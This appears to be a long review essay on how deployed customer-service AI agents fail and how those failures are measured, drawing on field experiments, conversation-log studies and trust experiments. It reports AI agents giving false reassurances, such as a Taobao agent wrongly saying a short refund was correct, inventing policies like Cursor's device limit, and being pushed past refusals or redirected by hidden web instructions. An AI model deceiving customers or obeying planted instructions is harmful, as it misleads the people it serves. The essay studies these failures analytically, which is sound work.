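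If a broker's AI agent answers customers' questions about fees and the firm keeps no usable record of the conversations, the firm can't show that anyone supervised them, even if every answer was right. For an airline or a retailer, records have a more practical use, which is to help explain what an agent said. Air Canada could offer no better account of its chatbot than Moffatt's screenshot, and Woolworths could explain the birthday remarks only because somebody knew about the old scripts.

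### What a case can prove

A single well-documented incident can prove that a failure is possible in a deployed system. The Instagram takeovers showed that a large technology company had left out the check that guards against the confused deputy problem, and that attackers found the gap before the company did. Before then, an operator might have dismissed the problem as one found only in textbooks. The Air Canada decision shows that at least one tribunal made an operator pay for its chatbot's false answer.

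None of these cases provides a failure rate. Calculating one from the 20,225 Instagram accounts would require the number of recovery requests the assistant handled. If it handled 2 million in those weeks, at most about 1% ended in a takeover, compared with at most about 0.1% if it handled 20 million. The figure also doesn't show whether the assistant made account theft more common overall. Thefts were already frequent enough in 2024 for the attorneys general to complain, and the assistant may have helped many locked-out owners recover their accounts.

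The press also reports an unrepresentative selection of failures. Suppose one airline's agent misstates the refund rules to 1,000 customers a year, and one of them complains publicly. Another airline's agent swears at ten customers a year, and one of them posts a screenshot. Each airline would be in the news about once a year, though the first misled a hundred times as many people as the second offended.

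A failure is more likely to become public if it is funny, like DPD's poem, if the victim is famous, or if customers discuss their problems publicly. The Instagram accounts that attackers seized around that time included one belonging to the Obama White House, although Meta has not said how they did it. Cursor's customers are software developers, who discuss technical problems on public forums, and they soon found that others had been given the same explanation. A pensioner who gets a wrong answer about her baggage allowance is less likely to discuss it with other customers.

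The customer also has to discover the mistake. Moffatt discovered it when Air Canada rejected the application. If the chatbot had said that no bereavement fares existed, there would probably have been no dispute and no ruling. Public cases therefore probably underrepresent false refusals and mistakes in the customer's favour.

Counting news stories or database entries doesn't solve the problem. Slashdot's readers pointed out that the site had already run the Cursor story three days earlier, so a careless count would include the same failure twice. A database entry can also state a disputed cause in its title, as the one on Olive does. A researcher counting failures caused by model upgrades might include Olive, while one who relied on Woolworths' statement would attribute at least some of Olive's remarks to a human scriptwriter.

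An operator can still use these cases to test its own agent without knowing how common the failures are. An airline can ask its agent about a rule that doesn't exist, compare 50 fares the agent quotes with those in the booking system, and ask it to send a stranger's itinerary to an email address that isn't on file. If the agent sends the itinerary even once, the airline has a fault to fix.

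## Field experiments and logs from deployed agents

The software around a deployed agent records both successful and failed conversations, so an operator can calculate failure rates that news stories and court rulings can't provide. The operator can also run an experiment by giving the agent to some workers and comparing their results with everyone else's.

### An agent on Taobao

Alibaba ran a field experiment on its shopping site Taobao, where remote workers answer customers by chat. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One of the researchers works for Alibaba. The company randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent and 345 to work without one. Nobody had the agent during the first two weeks of August 2024. From 15 to 31 August, it answered some of the first group's chats, while the control group still answered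 all of its own. The two groups handled 680,676 chats over the month.

The agent handled only chats about standard problems, which made up 5.8% of the total. It identified the problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, asked questions, and followed the same written procedures as the human workers. One monitoring program checked for signs of frustration and another for requests beyond the agent's abilities. Either could transfer the chat to the supervising worker, who could also step in unprompted.

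Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed when the agent arrived. For worker $i$ on day $t$, they estimated

$$Y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Treat}_{it} + \theta_i + \mu_t + W_{i,t-1} + \epsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, such as the average rating, and $\text{Treat}$ is 1 for a worker who has the agent that day and 0 otherwise. $\theta_i$ removes lasting differences between workers, $\mu_t$ removes differences between days, $W$ adjusts for the previous day's workload and customers, and $\epsilon$ is random error. The effect of the agent is $\beta_1$.

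On the standard problems, chats became 16.8% shorter, but customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.64). The average rating across all chats was 3.57.

The agent's effect on repeat contacts, in which a customer comes back about the same problem within seven days, is less clear. This happened after 43% of all chats. The agent raised the rate by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it made little difference. But the estimate is also compatible with an increase of about 5 points, and they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points when they analysed the data by hour instead of by day. The agent may therefore have solved slightly fewer problems than people did.

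Customers whose problems the agent couldn't handle did a little better when their worker had access to the agent. Their chats were 1.8% shorter and their ratings 0.09 points higher than in the control group. Wang and colleagues think the agent freed the workers to concentrate. But the workers spent only 6 seconds less away from each of these chats, compared with an average of more than 200, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

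Across all chats, the agent reduced the time spent by 3.2% and did not significantly change ratings or repeat contacts. Unhappy customers were such a small share of the total that an operator looking only at these overall figures might conclude that the agent had no effect on quality.

### When a person takes over

The agent rarely worked alone. Wang and colleagues examined 11,069 of its chats, and a worker took over in 65% of them. They compared each chat with a similar one that a control worker had handled from the start:

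| What happened | Share of chats | Chat time | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

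The percentages for chat time are coefficients from a regression on the logarithm of the time, read directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. The exact change is $e^{\beta}-1$, where $\beta$ is the coefficient. A coefficient of 0.191 means that chats took 21% longer, and 0.408 means 50% longer. Chats that the agent finished alone were about 48% shorter, not 64.6%.

When a human took over because the agent couldn't solve the problem, the customer lost some time but ended up about as satisfied as one who had talked to a person throughout. When a human took over after a frustration alert, they didn't repair the damage. The chat took much longer, the customer was more likely to contact the service again, and the rating was almost a full point lower.

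One possible reason is that the workers made less effort. After a frustration alert, they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical handover. Based on the messages, a language model classified the workers as proactive in 44% of the frustrated chats and 58% of the technical ones. In the frustrated chats, they also asked fewer targeted questions and offered less specific solutions, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when they expect to fail. Pay may matter too, since the only quality bonus the researchers mention for this period applied to chats that the agent couldn't take.

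Workers' share of the exchanges in a chat is an imperfect measure of their effort. They contributed 43% of the exchanges in the frustrated chats and 65% in the technical ones, but a worker who joins a conversation late will have a smaller share however hard she tries. She may also have fewer questions to ask if the customer has already explained everything to the agent.

Timing is the other likely reason. The frustration alerts tended to come late, when customers' messages had become considerably more negative. Technical handovers and unprompted takeovers came much earlier. The rating loss after an unprompted takeover was 0.52 points, a little over half the loss after a frustration alert. An operator could reasonably make its frustration detector more sensitive in response, though this would also lead to more handovers. But Alibaba didn't randomise the timing, and workers who chose when to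 step in may have picked the chats that were easiest to rescue.

The comparison also makes late takeovers look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues matched chats on features such as the type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's record, so the chats were similar at the start. But every customer in the frustration group later became frustrated, or at least doubtful about the service, while many of the matched customers presumably didn't. Some of the frustrated customers would have been just as annoyed with a human. To isolate the effect of the takeover, the researchers would have to compare these customers with others who became equally frustrated while talking to a person, or randomly vary when the software hands over.

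Chats with a frustration alert accounted for only 18% of the total fall in ratings, while chats in which no human took over accounted for about 67%, assuming that each group's rating loss also applies to its unrated chats. Better handovers alone would therefore leave most of the loss in place.

It is unclear why customers disliked the chats that the agent finished by itself, since these customers were no more likely to get in touch again. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the agent's style of communication. Some customers may instead have given up without an answer, which would look the same as success in the data on repeat contacts. The experiment didn't test whether the agent could have recovered some goodwill by apologising or correcting itself.

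These results come from a 2024 system, and a current model might need less help and annoy fewer people. They also cover only standard problems, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would do with the other 94% of chats. Customers rated only 17% of chats, and frustrated customers seem to have done so more often. They rated 23% of chats in the frustration comparison, compared with 15% to 17% in the other three. Ratings also measure satisfaction rather than trust or reliance.

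### How often conversations go wrong

An operator that hasn't run an experiment can still study its logs. Hundreds of thousands of conversations are too many for people to read, so researchers use language models to label them.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude website in April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with its own tool, Clio. A model looked for friction in each conversation, described its source and the user's response, and judged whether the outcome was productive. To protect users' privacy, Clio then grouped similar conversations, and the Stanford researchers saw only descriptions and statistics for the groups.

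The model found friction in 49.7% of conversations. This is not a failure rate, because Shao and colleagues define friction as anything that slows the user's progress, which includes a vague request that takes an extra message to sort out. They traced the friction to these sources:

- In 42.0% of cases, the user and the model both contributed, typically because the user gave too little detail and the model misinterpreted the request.
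- In 38.6%, the model was the source. Most of these cases involved something it couldn't do, while hallucination accounted for 8.3% of all friction.
- In 19.4%, the user was the source, nearly always by leaving out necessary information.

The researchers checked the model's labels only lightly. For each question, they labelled ten conversations from a public dataset by hand, and the model initially agreed with them 56% of the time. They then rewrote the instructions until it agreed on all ten. Because they used the same ten conversations to improve the instructions and to measure the final agreement, that result is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on new conversations. Privacy rules prevented them from checking any of the labels on the Claude conversations.

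Claude's users also bring it all kinds of work, whereas a customer service agent has a narrower job and a policy to follow. Amazon's AIDA is a closer match. It answers employees' questions about subjects such as leave, expenses and computer problems, and can do tasks such as booking a meeting room. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 10,000 AIDA conversations from a 30-day period. Three language models divided each conversation into the user's separate goals and voted on whether each reply was good enough. If all three disagreed, a person decided.

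In a sample of 1,915 goals, 427 (22.3%) failed. A goal counted as failed if any reply was bad, even if the employee then rephrased the question and got the right answer. About a third of the goals that took more than one exchange failed.

The main causes differed from those in the Claude study. AIDA found no relevant information in 164 of the failures and the wrong information in 70, so search problems caused more than half. It misunderstood the employee in another 116. Technical errors caused 43 failures, and unnecessary refusals caused 17. When a goal had several bad replies, Piskala and colleagues counted only the cause of the first one.

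These causes may be wrong. The paper defines seven numbered error codes, but the models' labeling prompt, printed in the appendix, numbers four of them differently. For example, code 4 means "found nothing" in the paper's list and "misunderstood the question" in the prompt. This may be only a mistake in the appendix. But if the models used that prompt and nobody converted the codes, the 164 failures were misunderstandings, and Amazon would need to repair a different part of the system. People who checked the models' labels disagreed with at least one in about a quarter of cases, most often the cause.

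AIDA's success rate rose from 64% in February to 78% in April as Amazon connected more sources and upgraded the models. These changes probably caused much of the improvement, but without a control group, it is impossible to tell how much came from employees learning which questions the assistant could answer.

### What users do about it

Claude's users actively tried to solve the problem in 78.7% of conversations with friction, most often by correcting a misunderstanding or supplying something that was missing. They made this kind of repair in 49.7% of conversations with friction, and 61.8% of those repairs had a productive outcome. Productive repairs alone therefore occurred in about 31% of conversations with friction. An outcome counted as productive if the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning, even if the user didn't finish the task.

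Users who challenged the model's reasoning had a productive outcome 81.5% of the time, and those who corrected a factual error did 76.8% of the time. Rewording a request was less successful. For example, when people reworded a request after removing an image, the outcome was unproductive 40.4% of the time. This doesn't prove that challenging the model works better, since someone who can correct a mistake already knows part of the answer, and an airline's customers seldom know the refund rules that well.

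Operators wouldn't welcome every active response. The category includes users who claimed authority or invoked an emergency to push the model past a refusal. The user who posed as a supervisor in the refund case would count as actively recovering from friction.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to estimate how often users don't notice a failure, or notice it but don't mention it. They used 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users had agreed to make public in return for free access. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 63% of the conversations as failures. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and in another 9% the signs were mixed. A monitoring system that relied on complaints and corrections would have caught about 12% of the failures.

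The 79% figure is partly due to how short the conversations were. In 63% of them the user wrote only one message, so they had no later message in which to complain. Among the longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. That is still high, and probably more relevant to an airline, whose agent usually has to ask for a reservation number before it can do anything.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single messages to newer models, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to less than 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user was there to react to the new answers.

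Amazon's employees also rarely complained. They gave explicit negative feedback in 0.9% of sessions with a single exchange and 2.65% of longer ones, although more than a fifth of goals failed. Some of those who persisted eventually got the right answer, which would explain part of the gap between failures and complaints. Even so, an operator that relied on the thumbs-down button would have missed most of the failures.

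### Errors that never reach a person

Sometimes the software detects an error, but nobody who could fix it finds out. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 such incidents in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs himself. The assistant carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising the day's news and notes, and sends him the results. In each incident, the system was failing for between 13 hours and 60 days while all of its automated checks reported that it was healthy.

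In five of the incidents, one part of the software discarded the error or removed the useful details before passing it on. For example, an evening summary failed two days running with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The cause was a backup AI service that had used up its free quota. The service had reported this, but three programs in turn shortened the message until nothing helpful was left.

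In four others, the assistant produced a convincing story. One began when a faulty character in a text from the web made a request to a language model fail. A badly designed logging function saved the error messages where the summary of Wu's notes should have been. The next model received these messages as source material and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The assistant sent the analysis to Wu in his regular digest.

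Better training against guessing might not have prevented this, as with an outdated baggage page. The fix was to send error messages to a separate channel, so that they could no longer end up in a model's source material. An airline's agent could fail similarly if its refund tool timed out and returned an unclear message, and the agent then told the customer that a refund was in progress.

The longest incident lasted 60 days. The computer's security settings blocked both a backup and the tools Wu used to investigate. These tools returned nothing, which the system recorded as a normal result. Similarly, if an airline's booking system returns an empty list when it blocks a search, the agent may tell a customer that she has no reservation. Separate responses for "not found" and "access denied" would prevent this.

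Wu discovered about 70% of the failures by reading what the assistant sent him, even though the system had 4,286 automated tests. The tests may still have been useful, since the study did not include any failures they caught early. When he reviewed the first 15 incidents, he judged that his audit system could not have fully prevented any of them, but that the checks he had since added would at least partly block 13 from happening again.

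The study covers one unusual system, and its owner studied it with the help of an AI model that had also helped to build it. The 70% figure and the mix of causes may not apply to an airline. Unlike most customers, Wu knew what his assistant was supposed to send and could recognise when something looked odd. The study leaves out any failure that was still unnoticed when it ended.

### Why unnoticed failures don't lower ratings

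One of the Taobao chats shows how easily a failure can go unmeasured. A customer who had paid 653 yuan for a product was refunded only 598. The agent replied that it had checked the refund and there was no problem. She persisted, and a worker who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee. If she had believed the agent, she would have lost 55 yuan. The agent would still have done well on all three of the experiment's measures, because the chat would have been short, she would probably not have contacted Taobao again, and she might have given it five stars.

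A model that labels the log might also miss this failure, because it can't check whether the agent's reply is true without access to the payment records. Piskala and colleagues acknowledge that their method may undercount hallucinations for this reason. The Claude study has the same weakness, since a false answer that the user believes causes no visible friction.

Random assignment rules out some other explanations. If an airline lets customers choose between an agent and a human, those with difficult problems may choose the human, making the human appear to do worse. Customers who ask for a human may also be harder to please. Alibaba assigned its workers at random and didn't change how it distributed chats among them, so the agent very likely caused the difference in ratings on standard problems.

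Randomisation can reveal failures that no customer noticed, provided the operator compares the right records. Suppose an airline randomly assigns 10,000 refund requests to its agent and another 10,000 to its staff. The staff grant 900 refunds and the agent grants 600. This gap is too large to be due to chance, so at least one of them is misapplying the policy. The airline would still have to examine individual cases to find out which.

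An airline that can't run such an experiment can check a random sample of conversations against its booking records and policy. The sample has to include conversations with good ratings, because a customer who believed a false answer may well have rated the conversation highly. If the airline checks 300 conversations and finds no errors, the true error rate is very probably below 1%.

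## Experiments on how people respond to errors

An operator can see from its logs what customers did after a failure, but seldom whether the failure changed how much they trust the agent. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing who sees an error. The best-known experiments of this kind predate today's agents and used a statistical forecasting model.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five experiments in which people bet on forecasts by either a statistical model or a person. In the largest, 1,036 people recruited online guessed how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They knew a few facts about each state, such as its population rank, and the model used the same facts.

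Before betting, one randomly chosen group saw ten of the model's forecasts next to the correct answers. Another group made ten forecasts of their own and saw the correct answers, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own next forecast or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $1. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the published data, confirms the paper's results for this experiment and gives the numbers behind these percentages:

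| Forecasts seen before betting | People | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 267 | 54.3% |
| Their own | 261 | 60.2% |
| The model's | 253 | 43.9% |
| Both | 255 | 41.6% |

Most people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts bet on the model rather than on themselves, so they had no general dislike of algorithms. Seeing its forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, reduced the share who chose it from 57.2% to 42.7%. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people less likely to bet on their own forecasts, although these were off by about twice as many ranks as the model's. Betting on the model would have earned an average of 49 cents, compared with 30 cents for people's own forecasts.

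Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that compared groups, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than those who had never seen it perform. In the fourth, with 410 people, the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.11), but it was clear in one of the other three, a larger repeat with 1,036 people.

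Some loss of confidence in the model may have been a correction, since it did make mistakes and people may have expected fewer. But betting on themselves was harmful, because they were the worse forecasters. Their stated confidence doesn't fully explain these bets. In the largest experiment, people who saw both sets of forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.36 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.90, but most still bet on themselves. A survey of their confidence would have been misleading about how they bet.

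*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a "single-error shock", in which one visible mistake greatly reduces trust because people expect AI to be flawless. The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues are weak evidence for this, because participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, not one. They are better evidence that a customer might stop using an airline's AI agent after several mistakes and phone an employee instead, even if the employee makes more mistakes.

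### When the aversion is weaker

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found that participants' aversion to algorithms disappeared as the AI error they learned about became smaller, or the human error became larger. A customer might therefore forgive an agent that gives a slightly wrong boarding time more readily than one that invents a refund rule.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. An airline could apply this to rebooking by letting the customer adjust the agent's suggested itinerary, but not to the refund rule, which the customer has no right to change.

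People also differ a good deal in how they respond to algorithms. In an investment experiment, *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* found about as many people who favoured algorithms as avoided them. Those who expected less of an algorithm gave more weight to its mistakes. An average fall in trust could therefore reflect a large fall among some customers and almost none among others.

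Researchers disagree on what algorithm aversion is. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the better option, while others use it for any basic disapproval of an algorithm. Under the second definition, a customer who sensibly avoids a bad agent counts as averse.

The largest summary of consumer research suggests that resistance to AI is now small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people. They report the average as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

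$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

The average effect was −0.21. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person dealing with AI would respond less favourably than one in the comparison group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. But these results concern resistance to AI in general, so they don't show that people have become more forgiving after an error.

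MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) reports that a separate meta-analysis of 163 studies found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't need a personal approach. A question about the baggage allowance meets both conditions, but a request for a bereavement fare may not. The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. In one, people responded most negatively to AI with a physical body, while in the other they responded more favourably to it than to algorithms without one. The conclusions about which kinds of AI people accept are therefore less certain than the large samples would imply.

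### Paying to use a tool that makes mistakes

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to errors by a generative tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Although the tool was not a conversational agent, participants had to decide whether to rely on it with money at stake. The 577 American participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and saw one, three or five failures. The failures were on the easiest diagrams for some participants and on the hardest for others.

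Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn $0.50 for each success. The software drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance is worth, because a lower bid risks missing a good deal and a higher one risks overpaying.

A person who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and cared only about average earnings, would bid that rate times $0.50. The actual bids were lower and varied much less:

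| Failures seen in ten tasks | Average bid | Expected reward at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors reduced reliance, and both decreases were statistically significant, but bids fell by only 6 cents while the expected reward fell by 20. If anything, people reacted too little to the errors. They may have had good reasons, since they wrote their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted their own skill. Ten attempts are also a small sample, so it was reasonable to give some weight to earlier experience with AI. Everyone saw at least one failure, so the experiment can't measure the effect of the first one.

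Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to do more damage than failures on hard ones, because a person would find the easy diagrams simple. The average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Easy failures did lower people's stated expectations of AI slightly more. As with the forecasts, what people said differed from what they did with their money.

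### Who should correct the mistake?

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) built a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made small talk with participants and then told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, a webpage, or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry. The conversation took about 15 minutes in total.

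The researchers recruited 120 people, 40 for each group, although the reported statistics imply that they analysed only 102. All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by about the same amount, between 2.6 and 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. The ratings of Drew differed:

| Who made the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (out of 7) | Drew's expertise (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
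| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Self-correction differed from the other two methods by a Cohen's d of about 0.6, so a randomly chosen person from the self-correction group would rate Drew higher than a randomly chosen person from either of the other groups about two-thirds of the time. Several participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. In the group corrected by Dr. Kerry, one participant suspected that Drew had been friendly to cover up a lie.

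The experiment shows only that self-correction left Drew with better ratings than the alternatives did. It doesn't establish Sen and Lee's conclusion that only self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility, because participants rated Drew only after the correction, and no group talked to a Drew that made no mistake or one whose mistake went uncorrected. Drew's own correction may have limited the damage, or it may have raised Drew's ratings above where they started.

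They also found that participants who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew made the correction. The correlation was 0.38 in that group and close to zero in the others. Their claim that four measures of the relationship explain 82.5% of the variation in belief change is less convincing. The published figures are consistent with a regression without a constant term, which can greatly inflate that percentage.

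An experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues may be more relevant to customer service because its agents carried out tasks. Sen and Lee report that its participants saw agents that corrected their own errors as more capable than agents that made none. This is encouraging, but it is also a reason for caution, because an agent that makes mistakes is less reliable than one that doesn't. If people trust it more after a correction, their trust may be less well calibrated.

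An airline's agent also has to discover its own mistake, whereas Drew's designers did this for Drew. If the agent has told a customer that she can claim her fare back within 90 days, it may have no reason to reconsider until she applies. A sycophantic agent might even "correct" a true answer because she objects to it. That would look just as honest as correcting a real mistake, and might earn the same trust.

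### Which apology do people prefer?

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, tested three kinds of apology on 162 participants. A rote apology was "I'm sorry" followed by the right answer. An explanatory apology added the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one mentioned the trouble the mistake might have caused. Participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice, saw two possible apologies and chose the better one.

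There was one scenario for each type of error. The factual error was a reservation time in the wrong time zone, the hallucination was a reference to a research article that didn't exist, and the bias was a suggestion that Alice consider nursing or teaching when she was interested in engineering. The researchers ranked the apologies with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option $i$ a strength $s_i$ so that

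$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

For the factual error, participants preferred the explanation to empathy, and both to the rote apology. For the bias, they preferred empathy to both alternatives. Some participants thought an explanation that blamed the training data sounded like an excuse. For the hallucination, the explanation ranked first, but none of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

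The experiment measured which apologies people preferred, not how much trust each one restored. Someone might prefer a polite explanation and still never use the chatbot again. Every version included an apology, and every time the chatbot fixed the problem and Alice ended up satisfied.

Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether people would trust the chatbot to be right next time. People were significantly more willing to do so after the factual error, a time-zone mix-up, than after the bias or the hallucination. They may find invented sources and bias more worrying than ordinary mistakes. But the study used only one scenario for each type of error, so the result could also mean that people found this particular mix-up easy to understand.

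The preference for explanations creates a problem for operators. The researchers wrote the explanations, but a deployed agent would usually have to generate its own, and it may be unable to identify why it made the mistake. Cursor's support agent, for example, invented a device limit to explain the logouts. An agent should probably give a cause only if the operator's software has recorded it, and otherwise admit the error and fix it.

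Sen and Lee cite research with robots in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures. In another study, trust rose above its original level when participants were shown that the system had improved. An airline may regain more trust by telling a customer that it has corrected its refund page than by offering a warm apology alone.

### Wrong answers that people accept

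All these experiments made sure participants knew about the errors by showing them the correct answer, the failed diagram or Alice's complaint. Real users often don't find out about errors. Potts and Sudhof studied ChatGPT conversations and found that half of the failures in the longer ones produced no visible sign of a problem.

An operator should expect a false answer to lower average trust by less when some customers don't notice it. Suppose that noticing a false answer lowers a customer's trust by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. If half of the misled customers notice, average trust among them all falls by only 0.4 points. The other half still trust the agent and may act on the false answer, so an operator that measured only average trust might wrongly take the smaller fall as a good sign.

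Over-reliance, which means depending on a system when it is wrong, tends to affect people who know little about the subject. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research on radiologists in which novices were more easily misled by wrong AI advice, while experienced doctors were more likely to ignore correct advice. An airline's customers resemble the novices because few of them know the fare rules.

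Bean and colleagues (2026) tested how well the public makes medical decisions with chatbots in a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*. The 1,298 participants read scenarios and had to identify possible conditions and decide what to do, for example whether to call an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. Tested alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used them identified relevant conditions in under 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in under 44.2%, no better than the control group.

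Over-reliance can't be the whole explanation, because people who received and followed the models' standalone answers would have done much better. Much went wrong during the conversation, before anyone had to decide whether to trust the answer. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Still, operators can't tell from a model's score on complete questions how well a customer will do with its help.

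### Does it help if the agent sounds unsure?

One way to reduce over-reliance is to have the agent express doubt. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which found that first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", can make people looking up information rely less on wrong answers.

Whether this leaves customers better off depends on which answers they stop believing. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A customer who believes everything is misled ten times. If the agent sounds doubtful every time, she might reject five of the wrong answers but also 20 of the right ones, and make 20 unnecessary phone calls as a result. If it sounds doubtful mainly when it is wrong, she could avoid the same five mistakes with two or three unnecessary calls. An experiment therefore has to measure acceptance of right and wrong answers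 separately.

The agent could also decline to answer. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with a series of personal finance decisions. They randomly assigned people to an AI that advised on every decision or to one that withheld advice on some decisions and told people that it advised selectively. The researchers chose at random when to withhold advice, so the advice was equally good in both groups.

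People who rated their own expertise highly accepted more of the advice when the AI offered it selectively, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement, while people who rated their expertise low tended to accept less. An airline's agent that declines to answer some questions could therefore be less persuasive to the customers who most need its help, even when the answers it does give are right.

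Because all the advice was appropriate, the experiment could not test whether abstention helps people reject bad advice. It did find that when the AI always advised, people with high perceived expertise became less receptive as the session went on, even though the advice was never wrong and they received no feedback. So if an airline's frequent flyers gradually stop using its agent, errors may not be the reason.

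### Following an agent's requests

Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2021), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, ran an online experiment in which a customer-service chatbot asked people for feedback on the service. Participants were more likely to agree if the chatbot communicated in a more human-like way, or if it had first asked a smaller favour, a sales method known as the foot-in-the-door technique.

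Giving feedback is harmless and takes a few minutes, but an assistant could also use a warm manner and a small first request to ask for something harmful. If a hidden instruction in a web page got a traveller's assistant to ask for her card number, these methods might make her more likely to provide it.

Adam and colleagues did not vary whether the chatbot had made a mistake, so their experiment can't show whether an earlier error reduces compliance. The forecasting and diagram experiments are more relevant, because people in them became less willing to depend on a system after seeing it fail. A customer who catches an agent misquoting a fare would plausibly also be slower to follow its next instruction. She might still comply if the request seems unrelated to the error, such as one for her reservation number, or if she has no other way to change her flight.

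### Errors are not security failures

None of the experiments described here involved an attack. Participants saw wrong forecasts, failed diagrams and false statements, but no agent gave their details to a stranger or obeyed a fraudster. The results therefore can't support the claim that jailbreaks reduce trust, and a figure such as Drew's 0.8-point difference isn't a sound basis for estimating the effect of a data leak.

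*Dark Side of Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analytic review of consumer research, sensibly separates perceived privacy invasion from perceived errors as possible sources of distrust. Perceived invasion is also different from a security failure. A customer may feel that an agent is prying when it asks for her date of birth, even if it has never leaked anything.

The effects on trust are likely to differ by type of failure. A false answer reaches the customer directly, but most customers never learn that someone else has talked an agent into a forbidden refund. The person who got the refund may trust the agent less to enforce rules but be more eager to use it. If an agent leaks personal data, the victims may learn of it only from a breach notice or the news, and they may blame the company rather than the agent.

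A leak may also damage a different kind of trust. Sen and Lee distinguish failures of competence, such as a mistake, from failures of integrity, such as dishonesty. A customer could see a leak as either, depending on whether she thinks the company made an honest mistake or knowingly neglected her security. Drew was able to correct its own mistake, but an agent can't retract an itinerary that it has already sent to a stalker.

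An experiment could test these possibilities by randomly assigning people to hear that an airline's agent had misquoted a fare, that an attacker had obtained passengers' itineraries from it, or that it had worked normally. Researchers would record whether people asked the agent about baggage and whether they gave it a passport number. If hearing about the attack made people less likely to give a passport number but no less likely to ask about baggage, they would be distinguishing the agent's accuracy from its security, as Lee and See's idea of functional specificity suggests.

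### From a short session to a customer relationship

The experiments with chatbots measured trust within minutes of the error, and often in situations participants only imagined. Someone who reads about Alice's missing reference hasn't spent an afternoon looking for it. The stakes in the forecasting and diagram experiments were real but small, at most a dollar per decision in the largest forecasting experiment. Higher stakes could make people angrier after an error or more careful about checking the agent's answers beforehand, so it isn't clear which way the results would change.

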